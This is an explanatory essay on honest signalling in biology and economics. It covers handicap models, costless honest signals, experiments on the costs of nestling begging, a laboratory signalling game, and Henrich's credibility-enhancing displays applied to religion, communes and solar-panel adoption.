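Grafen's example gives a male's fitness as $w = p^r q^a$, where $q^a$ is his chance of survival, $p^r$ is his number of mates, and $r$ reflects how choosy females are. Take one male with $q = 0.8$ and another with $q = 0.4$. Raising advertising, $a$, from 1 to 2 cuts the first male's chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.64 and the second's from 0.4 to 0.16. If the extra advertising brings either male 50% more mates, the first male's fitness rises by 20% and the second's falls by 40%.

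How much a male advertises also depends on his rivals. In Grafen's model, each male has to advertise enough that a slightly worse one won't copy him, so adding worse males at the bottom of the range raises the advertising of every male above them. This is another reason not to treat the size of a display as a direct measure of the male's quality.

Godfray's 1991 model of begging chicks comes closest to preference strength, because the chick knows how much it needs food and the parent doesn't. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) classes it as a model in which the benefits differ. A hungry chick gains more from the same meal than a well-fed one, so begging harder can be worthwhile for the hungry chick. The chore in the workshop works the same way.

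| Model | Hidden trait | Difference in benefits | Difference in costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spence | Productivity | None | Education costs productive workers half as much |
| Zahavi, 1975 version | Genetic quality | None needed | Same absolute cost, but a smaller share of a strong male's budget |
| Grafen | Male quality | None needed | Advertising costs better males less, relative to what it gains |
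| Godfray | Need for food | Hungrier chicks gain more from being fed | None needed |
| Workshop chore | Preference strength | 10 against 4 | None |

### Honest signals that cost nothing

Grafen concluded that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap, and that persuasive signals must involve waste. The workshop's fines already cast doubt on this, since honest applicants paid nothing. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* gives a general proof that honest signals can have no cost, or even benefit the signaler.

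In the proof, a sender in state $q$ uses its signal to ask for an amount $z$. A receiver that knew $q$ would choose to give $\hat z$. The sender's fitness (or payoff, in a game between people) is $w = B + T$, where $B$ is the value of what it receives and $T$ is the positive or negative effect of the signaling itself. Without $T$, the sender would usually want more than $\hat z$.

Honesty requires that the sender do best by asking for exactly $\hat z$. The slope of $w$ must therefore be zero there, and its curvature negative, so that $\hat z$ is the top of a hill. Writing $B$ and $T$ as series around $\hat z$ and imposing these two conditions gives

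$$T(q,z) = D(q) - B'(\hat z)(z - \hat z) - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}B''(\hat z) + \varepsilon\right)(z - \hat z)^2 + \dots$$

where $B'$ and $B''$ are the slope and curvature of the benefit, and $\varepsilon$ is any positive number. The term with $B'$ cancels the temptation to ask for a little more. The squared term makes sure that the flat point is a peak. $D(q)$ is what the signal costs or brings an honest sender, and it is the only part of $T$ left when $z = \hat z$.

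Adding $B$ back in shows why $D$ doesn't affect honesty:

$$w = B(\hat z) + D(q) - \varepsilon (z - \hat z)^2 + \dots$$

Changing $D$ raises or lowers the whole hill without moving its peak. If $D$ is negative, signaling is costly for honest senders. If it is zero, signaling is free, and if it is positive, they benefit from signaling whatever the receiver does.

Suppose the organizer now hands out weekly hours and would like to give 5 to a strong wanter and 2 to a weak one. An hour is worth 10 to the strong wanter and 4 to the weak one, and $\varepsilon$ is 1. A weak wanter who asks for 5 hours instead of 2 gains 12 in workshop time but loses 21 through $T$, ending up 9 worse off. This holds whether an honest weak wanter loses 3 by applying, loses nothing, or gains something.

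The proof shows that honest signals don't have to be costly. It doesn't show that they are usually free, because $T$ depends on the sender's true state as well as on the request. A strong wanter can ask for 5 hours at no cost beyond the baseline, while the same request costs a weak wanter 21. The formula specifies the costs that honesty requires, but something in the world still has to impose them. The proof also doesn't cover how senders and receivers would reach an honest equilibrium.

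In models like Grafen's, honest senders bear positive costs because the models also assume that a stronger signal always costs more and that the worst senders don't signal and bear no cost. These assumptions fit the workshop's chore, since a longer chore costs more and anyone can stay home at no cost, but they don't fit the fines, under which a truthful strong claim costs no more than a weak one. So an observer should expect honest senders to bear real costs when the signal is a price or a chore, and little or no cost when reliable penalties deter faking.

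The slope and curvature also describe only small lies. The formula does not fix the later terms of the series, so $T$ could include an extra $+0.5(z - \hat z)^3$. With that term, a weak wanter would lose 0.5 by asking for one hour too many but gain 4.5 by asking for three too many. Anyone who designs penalties this way should check large exaggerations separately.

### The dispute over the handicap principle

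Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, want biologists to give up the principle. They argue that Zahavi made two incompatible proposals under one name. One was that a special kind of selection favors signals because they are wasteful. The other, from 1977, was that males invest in signals according to their condition. Penn and Számadó think Grafen's model supports only the 1977 idea.

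In Grafen's model, each male advertises at the level that maximizes his fitness, which is efficient even if the display looks extravagant. A low-quality male holds back because advertising more would lower his fitness. Waste plays no part in this explanation, so on this reading Grafen drew the wrong conclusion from a sound model.

Penn and Számadó add that costs to honest senders are neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty. In the workshop, a chore with a cost of 3 isn't sufficient because applicants with weak preferences would do it too. The fines show that such costs aren't necessary, since they keep people honest without costing truthful applicants anything. Penn and Számadó also argue that the costs biologists have measured, such as those of begging, are often lower than the handicap principle predicts.

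Számadó and colleagues go further and object to the phrase "costly signaling" because a cost can keep senders honest only in relation to a benefit. "Beneficial signaling" would therefore be just as accurate and just as misleading. They prefer to speak of trade-offs, situations where getting more of one thing means getting less of another. If all senders face the same trade-off, they all choose the same signal, and receivers learn nothing from it. Their examples include edible butterflies with the warning pattern of a toxic species.

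Fromhage and Henshaw (2022) take a middle position in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, agreeing that signals use up resources but treating this use as a balanced investment. Suppose a male divides 6 units between attracting mates and staying alive, and his fitness is the product of the two amounts. He does best with 3 and 3, for a fitness of 9. A male with 10 units does best with 5 and 5. If the poorer male copied the richer one's display, he would have 1 unit left for survival and a fitness of 5. The display therefore shows how much each male has, even though neither wastes anything.

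Fromhage and Henshaw prove that this holds quite generally when mating success and survival are multiplied together. It can fail if survival improves at a sharply increasing rate as males put more resources into it, because rich males may then put so much into survival that they display less. It can also fail when mating success and survival are added together. In one of their additive examples, every male puts 0.36 units into display and the rest into survival, so his display gives no information about his resources. Costs and rewards for people are often additive, as they are in the workshop, so this explanation may not apply to prices and chores.

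The best defense of costly signaling drops the claim about waste. Fraser argues that the theory was always about differences in cost, and that a signal counts as costly if it costs a dishonest sender more than an honest one. He illustrates this with a model by Lachmann and colleagues in which animals can advertise up to their true quality for free but die if they exaggerate at all. Lachmann and colleagues presented the model as a problem for costly signaling theory, but Fraser considers it an instance of the theory because the threat of a cost keeps the animals honest.

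On this view the workshop's fine is also a signal cost. Maynard Smith and Harper reject that classification in their standard overview, as do Searcy and Nowicki in theirs. They point out that honest senders may bear no cost when liars face punishment, and that we still need to explain why anyone bothers to punish liars.

Fraser replies that both overviews already count the risk of attack as a signal cost, and that punishment is another such risk. Attacking also takes energy, which biologists explain by what attackers gain. Punishers may gain something too, or may lose very little, because people who avoid a known liar were going to choose their partners anyway.

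Grafen uses the word "cost" almost as broadly. He discusses a model by Enquist in which two animals compete for food, and each can effortlessly signal that it is strong or weak. A weak animal that signals strength may end up fighting a strong one that doesn't back down. Grafen counts that fight as a cost of the signal, and notes that it is worse for the weak animal than for a strong one.

*A general model of biological signals* (Biernaskie and colleagues, 2018) likewise derives handicaps and effectively free signals from one theory. They attribute the difference to what the trait was like before animals began to use it as a signal.

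Penn and Számadó seem to be right about the original principle, since honest signals don't have to be wasteful and a large expense doesn't guarantee honesty. But both sides accept the honesty condition, and Penn and Számadó cite Fraser when they say that punishment is not a handicap. The remaining disagreement is largely about what to call a cost. The choice of words can still mislead someone who has to judge a display, because "costly signal" draws attention to what the sender spent, when it is more useful to know what the same act would have cost someone who cared much less.

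### Signals that everyone sends, and signals that some people fake

In a pooling equilibrium, different kinds of sender send the same signal. Suppose that the workshop's chore costs only 2, and the organizer refuses anyone who skips it because she assumes that they don't care. Strong and weak wanters then both do the chore to get in, so the organizer learns nothing from it. Spence shows that a pointless educational requirement can persist for the same reason, even if education costs everyone the same.

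Separation can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose half of the applicants are strong wanters and a lottery would give half of all applicants a slot. A strong wanter would expect to get 5 from the lottery and a weak one 2. When the chore costs 6, a strong wanter gets 4 and a weak one gets nothing. The chore sends every slot to a strong wanter, but it uses up more value than it creates, unless somebody needed the chore done. Spence's workers can all be worse off too. If half are productive and nobody signals, everyone earns 1.5, more than productive workers keep after paying for their education.

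Economists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Zeng's *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) examines Spence's model when a share $p$ of workers are less productive. In the separating equilibrium with the least education, the less productive workers get 1 and the productive ones keep 1.5 after paying for their education. If nobody gets an education, everyone earns $2 - p$. When only one worker in ten is less productive, everyone earns 1.9, which both groups prefer.

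The intuitive criterion, a widely used test for choosing between equilibria, still selects separation. A productive worker could get a small education, say 0.15, and point out that only a productive worker could gain from it. A less productive worker would get at most 1.85, which is below 1.9, while a productive one could get as much as 1.925.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected that this argument stops too early. If employers believed it, they would pay workers without an education a wage of only 1. The less productive workers would then get the small education too, and it would no longer show who is more productive. Zeng proposes that employers should instead expect whichever equilibrium the most productive workers prefer. In this example, that means pooling if at most half of the workers are less productive, and separation otherwise. The absence of costly displays is therefore weak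 evidence that nobody cares. If nearly everyone wants something badly, those who do may have little reason to use a costly display to stand out.

Some equilibria lie between full separation and pooling, with some senders faking and receivers believing the signal only some of the time. Suppose a quarter of the workshop's applicants are strong wanters and the chore costs 3, which is too little to deter weak wanters if doing it always earns a slot. The organizer will give someone a slot only if that person is at least as likely to be a strong wanter as a weak one.

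In the partly honest equilibrium, all the strong wanters and a third of the weak ones do the chore. The organizer gives a slot to three-quarters of the people who do it. A weak wanter who does the chore gains 3 on average from the chance of a slot and loses 3 by doing it, so faking and staying home are equally good. A strong wanter has an average net gain of 4.5. Among 100 applicants, 25 strong and 25 weak wanters do the chore, so the organizer has no reason to change her behavior either.

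The chore is still informative here. Strong wanters make up 25% of all applicants but 50% of those who do the chore, and everyone who skips it is a weak wanter. Strong wanters also do slightly better than they would under full separation with a chore that costs 6.

Biologists have studied the same possibility in the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a child has only one signal to show its need. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* notes that complete honesty in this game requires a fairly high cost. An equilibrium that is only partly honest is usually called "hybrid". People can reach a hybrid equilibrium too. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes a laboratory game by Rubin and colleagues in which players with conflicting interests developed partly informative signals.

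Grafen himself later softened the claim that stable signals must be honest. In *Dishonesty and the Handicap Principle*, Johnstone and Grafen (1993) argue that signals need only be honest on average, so some deception can persist without leading receivers to ignore the signal. An observer who catches one person faking a display therefore shouldn't dismiss everyone else who makes it. In the workshop, half of the people who did the chore were faking, but the organizer still learned something from seeing who did it.

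## Checking measured costs in animals and in the laboratory

The calculations so far took the costs of signaling as given, but an observer has to measure them, because a signal's appearance is a poor guide to its cost. The peacock's train is the standard example of a costly signal, yet *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* cites measurements showing that the train doesn't hamper the birds' movement. It could still have other costs, such as the cost of growing it.

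Biologists have studied the begging of nestling birds more closely than any other animal signal of need. This begging resembles a display of preference strength. Models such as Godfray's predict that begging harder is costly to the chick, and biologists have been looking for that cost for about four decades.

### Making chicks beg for longer

Early researchers measured how much oxygen begging chicks consumed and concluded that begging takes little energy. But even a small use of energy can matter to a growing chick. Moreno-Rueda and Redondo (2012), in *Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs*, note that chicks put only 13–28% of their energy into growth. If a chick puts 20% of its energy into growth and extra begging cuts that to 18%, it grows a tenth more slowly.

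Later researchers therefore looked for the harm directly. In a typical experiment, they take nestmates of similar weight into a laboratory and give them equal amounts of food. One chick is fed as soon as it opens its beak, while the other has to beg for a while first. The researchers then compare the chicks' growth and immune responses. To test immunity, they inject a harmless protein into the wing and measure the swelling, which is larger when the response is stronger.

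*Oxidative Stress Mediates Physiological Costs of Begging in Magpie (Pica pica) Nestlings* (Moreno-Rueda, Redondo and colleagues, 2012) measured the costs of begging in 32 magpie chicks over three days. In a test of immune response, the wings of chicks that begged for longer swelled by an average of 0.58 mm, compared with 0.69 mm for the others. The chicks that begged for longer also gained less weight (6 grams compared with 10), but this difference was statistically significant only after adjusting for immune response.

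The two groups had similar levels of oxidative damage, which reactive by-products of metabolism cause in cells. When the researchers adjusted for growth and immune response, however, damage rose with begging time. They concluded that the chicks had held back growth and immunity to limit the damage. This is plausible but less certain than the immune result, because begging may have changed both growth and immune response, and adjusting for variables that begging affects can create misleading associations.

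Moreno-Rueda and Redondo found a larger immune cost in 24 southern shrike chicks after one day, with swelling of 0.73 mm compared with 1.13 mm. *Pied flycatcher nestlings incur immunological but not growth begging costs* also reports an immune cost, in another species.

The evidence on growth is more mixed. By 2012, researchers had found that begging slowed growth in canaries, magpies and southern shrikes but not in house sparrows, ring doves or tree swallows. Diet may partly explain these differences. In an earlier experiment, shrikes fed moistened puppy food grew less if they begged for longer, but in a later one, shrikes fed boiled egg grew about equally well however long they begged. The difference between the two experiments wasn't statistically significant, though, so this is only weak evidence that diet matters.

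Some costs may also take time to appear. Two shorter experiments on house sparrow chicks had found no reduction in growth. In *A Long-Term Experimental Study Demonstrates the Costs of Begging*, Soler, Ruiz-Raya and colleagues (2014) kept up the treatment for five days with 81 chicks of the same species. The chicks that begged for longer had weaker immune responses within six hours. Their body condition (weight relative to wing length) was no worse for the first day and a half but clearly worse from 48 hours onward. They also used more energy over the five days.

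Nettle, Andrews and colleagues (2017), in *Early-life adversity accelerates cellular ageing and affects adult inflammation*, varied food and begging separately for ten days in European starling chicks. Less food and more begging each made telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, shorten faster, which is a marker of aging that weighing the chicks alone would not have revealed.

### The starlings that showed no harm

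Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, suspected that some of these results came from how researchers had treated the chicks. In many experiments, the chicks that begged longer were also stimulated more. Soler and colleagues, for instance, prompted one group every ten minutes and the other every thirty. The extra disturbance could raise stress hormones, which can weaken immunity even if begging does no harm.

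Parejo-Pulido and colleagues therefore carried pairs of spotless starling nestmates to every session together and played both of them the same recorded feeding call. One chick got its food as soon as it gaped. For the other, the researchers held forceps over its open mouth for an extra 30 seconds to keep it begging. They did this for two days with 58 chicks and then compared the two groups' weight, a stress hormone, seven measures of immunity and five of oxidative stress. None of the 14 measures differed significantly.

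| Species | Chicks | Days | Begging per hour, short and long groups | Begging per hour in the wild | Costs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 32 | 3 | 5 and 68 seconds | Roughly 40–100 seconds | Immunity; growth and oxidative damage after adjustment |
| Southern shrike | 24 | 1 | 2 and about 29 seconds | 100 seconds | Immunity |
| House sparrow | 81 | 5 | Under 10 and 360 seconds | Between the two groups | Immunity, body condition, energy use |
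| Spotless starling | 58 | 2 | 27 and 97 seconds | 59 seconds | None |

The starling experiment is the best controlled of the four, and it casts doubt on a general immune cost of begging. But it is only one experiment, and earlier researchers had reported immune costs in five species. Parejo-Pulido and colleagues also suggest that the people who measured the swelling in most earlier studies may have known which chicks had begged for longer. This can't explain the shrike result, because Moreno-Rueda and Redondo state that their measurer did not know.

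The starlings may also have borne costs that the experiment was too short or too small to detect. It ended around the point when the sparrows' condition began to suffer. Parejo-Pulido and colleagues count a confidence interval that includes zero as showing no relevant effect, but the interval for weight ran from about 2 grams lower to 2 grams higher, so a growth cost of a gram would fit their data.

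The begging times in the table suggest another reason for the disagreement. Shrikes in the long group begged for less than a third as long as wild shrikes do, and magpies in the long group begged for about as long as wild magpies. Those experiments therefore compared fairly ordinary begging with almost none, so they may have found a cost of begging itself rather than a cost of exaggerating.

### How well begging tracks hunger

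Parents can use begging to judge hunger only if hungrier chicks beg differently, however costly begging is. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido published the most detailed test of this so far, *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, in October 2026. They filmed 934 feedings in 24 wild broods of spotless starlings and recorded how long each chick had gone without food, how far it stretched when it begged and how soon it begged compared with its nestmates.

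Hungrier chicks stretched further and begged sooner, but the two cues together removed only 3–4% of the uncertainty about how long a chick had gone without food. The ranges of hunger associated with any two levels of stretching overlapped by 76% on average.

In the laboratory, the researchers tested chicks 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal. The share of displays that included a full stretch rose from 19% to 36% to 48%. The chicks usually reached their highest posture at once and then sank back through the lower ones, so an intermediate posture was often the end of a bigger display rather than a sign of moderate hunger. When a machine-learning program was used to infer hunger from the displays, most of its accuracy came from how quickly a chick responded and how far it stretched. The total duration of the display also helped, but parents usually hand over the food before the display ends.

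Begging therefore separates very hungry chicks from recently fed ones, but parents can learn little from it about the chicks in between. That may be enough for the parents. They brought a single item of food on about 94% of visits, so they only needed to pick out one of the hungriest chicks. Measuring how much more one sender wants something than another would require a much finer signal. The result fits the partly honest equilibria described earlier.

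### What it would cost a fed chick to beg

Suppose a chick that hasn't eaten for an hour can beg for 30 seconds without harm, but a chick that has just eaten would be worse off if it did the same. A researcher who measured only hungry chicks would find that begging does no harm. Faking hunger would still harm a fed chick, and that could be what keeps the signal honest.

To measure the cost of faking, researchers need chicks that beg more than their hunger warrants, but fed chicks don't beg. They might stay silent because faking is costly or because they have no urge to beg. In the starling experiment, forceps made a chick beg for longer than it otherwise would have, but the chick still hadn't eaten for about an hour. Parejo-Pulido and colleagues suggest that begging might have different costs for a full chick, such as lost sleep after a meal or reduced blood flow to the gut. An experiment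 on hungry chicks can't detect those costs.

Drugs are an imperfect way around this problem. Parejo-Pulido and colleagues mention some that act on histamine and may increase begging, but these also interfere with the immune response researchers want to measure. Martín-Gálvez and colleagues gave wild magpie chicks an appetite stimulant in 2011. The treated chicks got more food, grew into better condition and had stronger immune responses. But Moreno-Rueda and Redondo point out that these chicks did not beg for longer or in more intense postures, so they may never have borne the cost of exaggerating, and the result may not show that exaggeration benefits chicks.

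Even a well-measured cost of begging has to be compared with the food that begging brings in. Moreno-Rueda and Redondo tried to do this by giving some of the shrike chicks that begged for longer about 30% more food than the others. These chicks gained 4.8 grams, compared with 3.4 grams for the chicks that begged briefly on normal rations, but their immune responses were still 32% weaker. Whether they were better off overall depends on how much growth and immunity each contribute to survival, which nobody measured. The researchers also chose the amount of extra food arbitrarily, and wild parents might respond to the same begging with more or less.

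Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, show that the total cost of honest begging reveals very little by itself. Earlier models assumed that begging costs every chick the same, whatever its condition, and they predicted one particular cost for an honest signal. Without that assumption, many different costs work. For a parent and chick with the usual degree of relatedness, honest begging can cost

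$$1.5\,\alpha L + 0.75\,(1-\alpha)\,G$$

where $L$ is what the parent loses by giving this chick more food than the least needy chick would get, $G$ is what the chick gains from that extra food, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. If $L$ is 1 and $G$ is 4, the cost is 1.5 when $\alpha$ is 1, and 3 when $\alpha$ is 0. When $\alpha$ is 2, honest begging is free. The chick has no reason to exaggerate in any of these cases, because asking for slightly more than the honest amount adds the same cost in all of them. A researcher who measured only the total could get 0, 1.5 or 3 from equally honest chicks.

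### Setting the cost of a lie

A laboratory game avoids the problem of the fed chick, because the experimenters can set the cost of a lie. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022), Számadó, Samu and Takács ran such a game with 196 students in Budapest. In each of 20 rounds, a computer assigned half of the players to be receivers and half to be senders, some of high quality and some of low quality. Each sender chose one of two symbols. A receiver saw only the symbol and decided whether to give the sender a resource. The resource was worth 1,200 forints to any sender, and the receiver earned 1,200 forints for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing it to a low-quality one.

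The researchers varied the price of the stronger symbol for high-quality senders, who either paid 100 forints, paid nothing or received 100 forints. They separately varied the marginal cost, which is how much more the stronger symbol cost than the weaker one.

| Marginal cost of the stronger symbol | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing for any sender | 49% | 48% |
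| 1,500 forints for every sender | 56% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low-quality senders, 200 for high-quality ones | 71% | 58% |

The cost to honest senders did not significantly affect the share of honest signals, which was 60% when they paid 100 forints, 57% when they paid nothing and 59% when they received 100.

The receivers' behavior helps explain the last row of the table. They handed over the resource after 80% of the stronger symbols and 36% of the weaker ones, so choosing the stronger symbol was worth about 530 forints on average. That gain exceeds a marginal cost of 200 but not one of 1,500. In one version, a high-quality sender received 100 forints for the stronger symbol, but this honest signal still had a marginal cost of 200 because the weaker symbol would have paid 300.

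This is good evidence that the cost of cheating can keep people honest when honesty is free. It is weaker evidence that the cost to honest senders doesn't matter, because that cost varied by only 200 forints while the cost of cheating varied by 1,500. Receivers also did only slightly better than guessing, even under the most favorable conditions. By the last rounds, more than 90% of low-quality senders chose the weaker symbol, but so did about a third of high-quality senders, so cheating was not the main reason. Since every sender gained the same amount from the resource, the game did not test signals like begging, where senders differ in how much they want the resource.

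### What to record

A sender's total cost is usually the easiest to measure, but it is the least informative about honesty. It is more useful to record the marginal cost, or how much each step up in the display adds, along with what the sender gets from the receiver for that step. In the workshop example, this means measuring how much a second hour of chores costs an applicant and how much it improves their chance of getting a slot. Measurement should also continue long enough to catch slow costs like those in the sparrows.

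To find the cost of a display above the honest level, an observer has to measure it in someone who doesn't want the thing. This is easier with people than with chicks, because the observer can pay an indifferent person to make the display. If someone with no interest in the workshop will do the chore for 3, faking costs that person at most 3, however unpleasant the chore looks.

One such person isn't enough, because wealth and free time also affect the burden, as they did in the workshop. The observer should note both, and record the burden separately for people who want the thing a lot and people who want it a little, because an average over everyone can hide the one group that can fake the display with little burden.

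## Judging displays meant to show belief or commitment

People also use costly displays to show their beliefs or their commitment to a group. These displays are harder to interpret than the workshop chore because the burden depends on what the person thinks the act will achieve.

Suppose a woman makes a pilgrimage that costs her 6, hoping it will cure her bad back. If she puts the chance of a cure at $p$ and values the cure at $V$, she goes when $pV$ is at least 6. She might be 60% sure of a cure worth 10 to her, or 10% sure of a cure worth 60. An observer can't tell from the pilgrimage alone whether she has strong faith or a strong wish to be cured. An observer who assumed she was 60% sure would conclude only that the cure was worth at least 10 to her, even if it was worth 60.

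### Why actions persuade

People who learn from others risk picking up beliefs that those others don't actually hold, since it is easy to profess a belief. In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that learners reduce this risk by giving extra weight to actions that would be costly to someone who did not hold the professed belief. He called these actions credibility-enhancing displays, or CREDs.

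His standard example is a mushroom that someone says is safe to eat. The speaker loses nothing by lying, but eating the mushroom would be a serious risk for someone who didn't believe it was safe. Onlookers are therefore more likely to believe the claim if they see the speaker eat it.

Someone who eats a mushroom to show that she believes it is safe doesn't think she is sacrificing anything. Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues (2018) explain in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* that believers expect a credibility-enhancing display (CRED) to benefit them, while nonbelievers expect it to leave them worse off. An observer who looks only for suffering would miss many good CREDs, and might be too impressed by suffering that a nonbeliever would also have accepted.

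### How a costly practice can take hold

Henrich's model tracks a belief and a practice that the belief justifies, such as faith in a god and animal sacrifice to that god. A person can have both, just one, or neither. Learners tend to copy the people they meet who seem successful, so a practice that makes people visibly poorer should die out.

But learners in the model also distrust beliefs that people merely state, though less so when the speaker's behavior matches. Nonbelievers who consistently abstain from the practice also gain some credibility. People who already hold the belief find the practice more attractive because they think it benefits them.

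A simplified version, which uses these assumptions but not Henrich's own equations, shows how the belief and the practice can support each other. Let $\phi$ be the share of people who believe and $q$ the share who practice. Practicing makes someone less attractive to copy by $c$. Having both the belief and the practice adds $g$, which combines the extra credibility with the appeal that the belief gives the practice. Having neither adds $d$. If belief and practice are mixed at random in the population, the practice spreads when

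$$g\phi - d(1-\phi) > c$$

and the belief spreads when

$$gq > d(1-q)$$

Let $c = 2$, $g = 5$ and $d = 1$. The practice then spreads if more than half of the population believes, and the belief spreads if more than a sixth of the population practices. If 60% believe and 30% practice at the start, both spread to everyone. If only 10% believe and 10% practice, both disappear. If $c$ is above 5, the practice declines even when everyone believes.

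Henrich's model likewise has two stable states if the practice isn't too costly: one in which everyone believes and practices, and one in which nobody does either. But only the first is stable if believers think the practice benefits them more than it costs, as they might if they expect a reward after death, and consistent nonbelievers get no extra credibility.

These calculations don't depend on whether the belief is true. The practice doesn't have to help anyone either, so a whole population can settle on one that leaves everybody worse off.

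### The difference from signaling

On a signaling account, people who see a neighbor give generously to the church collection plate treat that neighbor as a more reliable friend and business partner. This treatment is worth more to people who plan to stay in the community, so only they find the donation worthwhile. In *Why aren't we all Hutterites?*, Sosis (2003) develops an account of this kind, in which rituals are hard-to-fake signs of commitment that help a group cooperate.

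Henrich argues that when children and doubters see people donate money, they conclude that the donors really believe in God, and come to believe in God themselves.

| | Signaling | CREDs |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to benefit | Senders who mean it, and the receivers who respond to them | Nobody |
| What keeps the display honest | The honesty condition: faking must cost more than it brings | Nothing in the model, which assumes that learners trust people whose actions match their words |
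| Does the sender act strategically? | The display has to respond to rewards, though the sender need not be aware of this | No |
| What the theory explains | How receivers pick out committed people | How the number of believers changes |
| What onlookers do | Favor the sender | Copy the sender |

Signaling theory could explain donations to the collection plate even if no churchgoers believed in God, as long as the donations kept out people who didn't care about the community. CRED theory requires belief, because belief makes the donation seem worthwhile.

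A cut hurts believers and nonbelievers equally, but it can still signal belief if believers benefit more from the ritual. A difference in benefits was also enough in the case of the workshop chore. Henrich thought his own theory explained ritual better than signaling did, partly because signaling seemed to him to require that rituals hurt nonbelievers much more than believers.

The two theories make different predictions. Signaling predicts that people who make the display really are better partners than those who don't. Some evidence for this comes from Israeli kibbutzim, where religious men who attended communal prayer more often also cooperated more in a game with real stakes. CRED theory makes no prediction about cooperation unless the belief itself encourages it, as belief in a god who punishes cheats might. It predicts that onlookers will adopt the belief because they think the sender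 holds it. The clearest evidence for it would be costly habits in diet or sleep that spread even though nobody treats the people who have them differently.

Few researchers have collected the data needed to compare the two theories. In 2020, Singh and Henrich tested both by asking people in a traditional community in Indonesia how they saw religious leaders who observed restrictions such as food taboos. The answers fitted both theories. But people can be wrong about who is trustworthy, so the answers can't show whether the leaders' self-denial was an honest signal.

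### Costly rules and the survival of communes

Communes are a natural place to study the effects of costly displays, because a commune fails if its members stop sharing the work. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected historical data on the restrictions and rituals that 83 American communes of the 19th century imposed on their members. Communes that demanded more tended to last longer, but only if they were religious.

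The lack of a pattern among secular communes is hard to explain if costs help simply by keeping out uncommitted people, since that should work in a secular commune too. It fits Henrich's idea that a practice needs a belief behind it. However, the secular communes may have made demands too similar for a pattern to show up.

The link between religion and survival also looks weaker in modern data. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) point out that most earlier studies compared communes without adjusting for their other differences. After adjusting for such differences among 454 modern American communes, they found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival. The number of residents, whether the commune owned its land and how long it had already lasted did matter.

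Bader and colleagues tested whether religion mattered, while Sosis and Bressler also tested whether costly demands did, so this isn't quite a failed replication. If religion helps a commune attract members or buy land, adjusting for population and land ownership would also hide some of its effect. Still, Bader and colleagues' finding is a good reason not to assume the 19th-century result holds generally.

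Even a solid link between costly rules and a commune's survival would not show what caused it. The rules might have put off people with little commitment (signaling), or seeing others obey them might have strengthened members' faith (CREDs). They might also have trapped people. A member who had handed over all his property and cut off his old friends may have stayed because he had nowhere else to go, and an outsider could easily mistake this for devotion.

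### Parents who practice what they preach

Most research on CREDs asks people how their parents behaved. When Kraft-Todd and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of only one published test of the theory, a survey of Americans by Lanman and Buhrmester. Respondents who remembered more religious displays by their caregivers were more likely to believe in God, even after adjusting for how religious their upbringing was overall.

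In *The Origins of Religious Disbelief*, Gervais, Najle and Caluori (2021) used the same questionnaire in a larger and more representative survey of 1,417 American adults, and committed to their analysis in advance. The questionnaire covers behavior such as going to services, being a good religious role model and making personal sacrifices for religion. They compared what it measures with other proposed causes of atheism, including a reflective style of thinking, which they measured with nine puzzles.

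Having seen few religious displays was the strongest predictor of disbelief, with a standardized coefficient of 0.28, compared with 0.13 for reflective thinking and 0.05 for being worse at taking other people's perspectives. Reflective thinking predicted disbelief only among people who had seen relatively few displays.

In *Predicting age of atheism*, Langston, Speed and Coleman (2020) analyzed data from 3,210 people and found that CREDs predicted becoming an atheist at a later age, even after adjusting for demographics, the quality of parenting and several other influences. But the effect depended on some of those other influences.

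The broadest survey so far covered nearly 25,000 people in Brazil, China, Denmark, Japan, the UK and the USA. According to Brunel University's *Study explains global rise in atheism*, parental upbringing and society's expectations were the strongest influences on belief in God. That fits CRED theory, but upbringing includes what parents say as well as what they do. The questions also differed between countries. *Cluster: Socialisation*, part of the project's codebook, lists one set for the four historically Christian countries and separate sets for Japan and China.

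These surveys rely on adults' memories of childhood, and people who have lost their faith may remember their parents as less devout than they were. A more important weakness for judging displays is that the questionnaire counts religious behavior without measuring what it would have cost a nonbeliever. In a town where everybody goes to church, a nonbeliever might lose more by staying home than by going. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that children tend to believe what their parents act on, but they only weakly support the idea that children respond to the cost.

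Results from Ireland suggest the effect may also be narrower than the theory implies. People who had seen fewer CREDs were more likely to leave Catholicism outright, but not more likely to reject the Church while still calling themselves Catholic. Believing that many priests were pedophiles predicted both, but not giving up belief in God. Religious hypocrisy seems to have damaged trust in the Church more than the faith it taught.

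### Organizers with solar panels

The best evidence about CREDs comes from rooftop solar power. Between 2012 and 2015, the Solarize CT campaign offered Connecticut residents a limited-time group price on solar panels. Each town had a volunteer organizer who encouraged others to sign up, and about a third of the organizers installed panels through the program themselves.

Kraft-Todd and colleagues compared 56 of these towns. In the near-final draft of their paper, organizers who installed panels recruited 38% more residents than those who did not. After adjusting for the type and timing of the campaign, they estimated a difference of about 19 installations per town, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 34.

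Organizers who installed panels might have been keener, or their towns might have had better installation companies. Kraft-Todd and colleagues therefore used the fact that some organizers' roofs were unsuitable, for instance because they got too little sun. A roof's suitability affects whether its owner can install panels but is probably unrelated to the owner's enthusiasm. Using only the differences in installation that roofs could explain, they estimated an effect of about 27 installations per town, with an interval from 10 to 45.

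This makes it likely that the organizers' installations helped cause the others, but it doesn't show that residents inferred anything about what the organizers believed. Someone who has installed panels can also answer practical questions about the process, and panels on a roof are themselves an advertisement.

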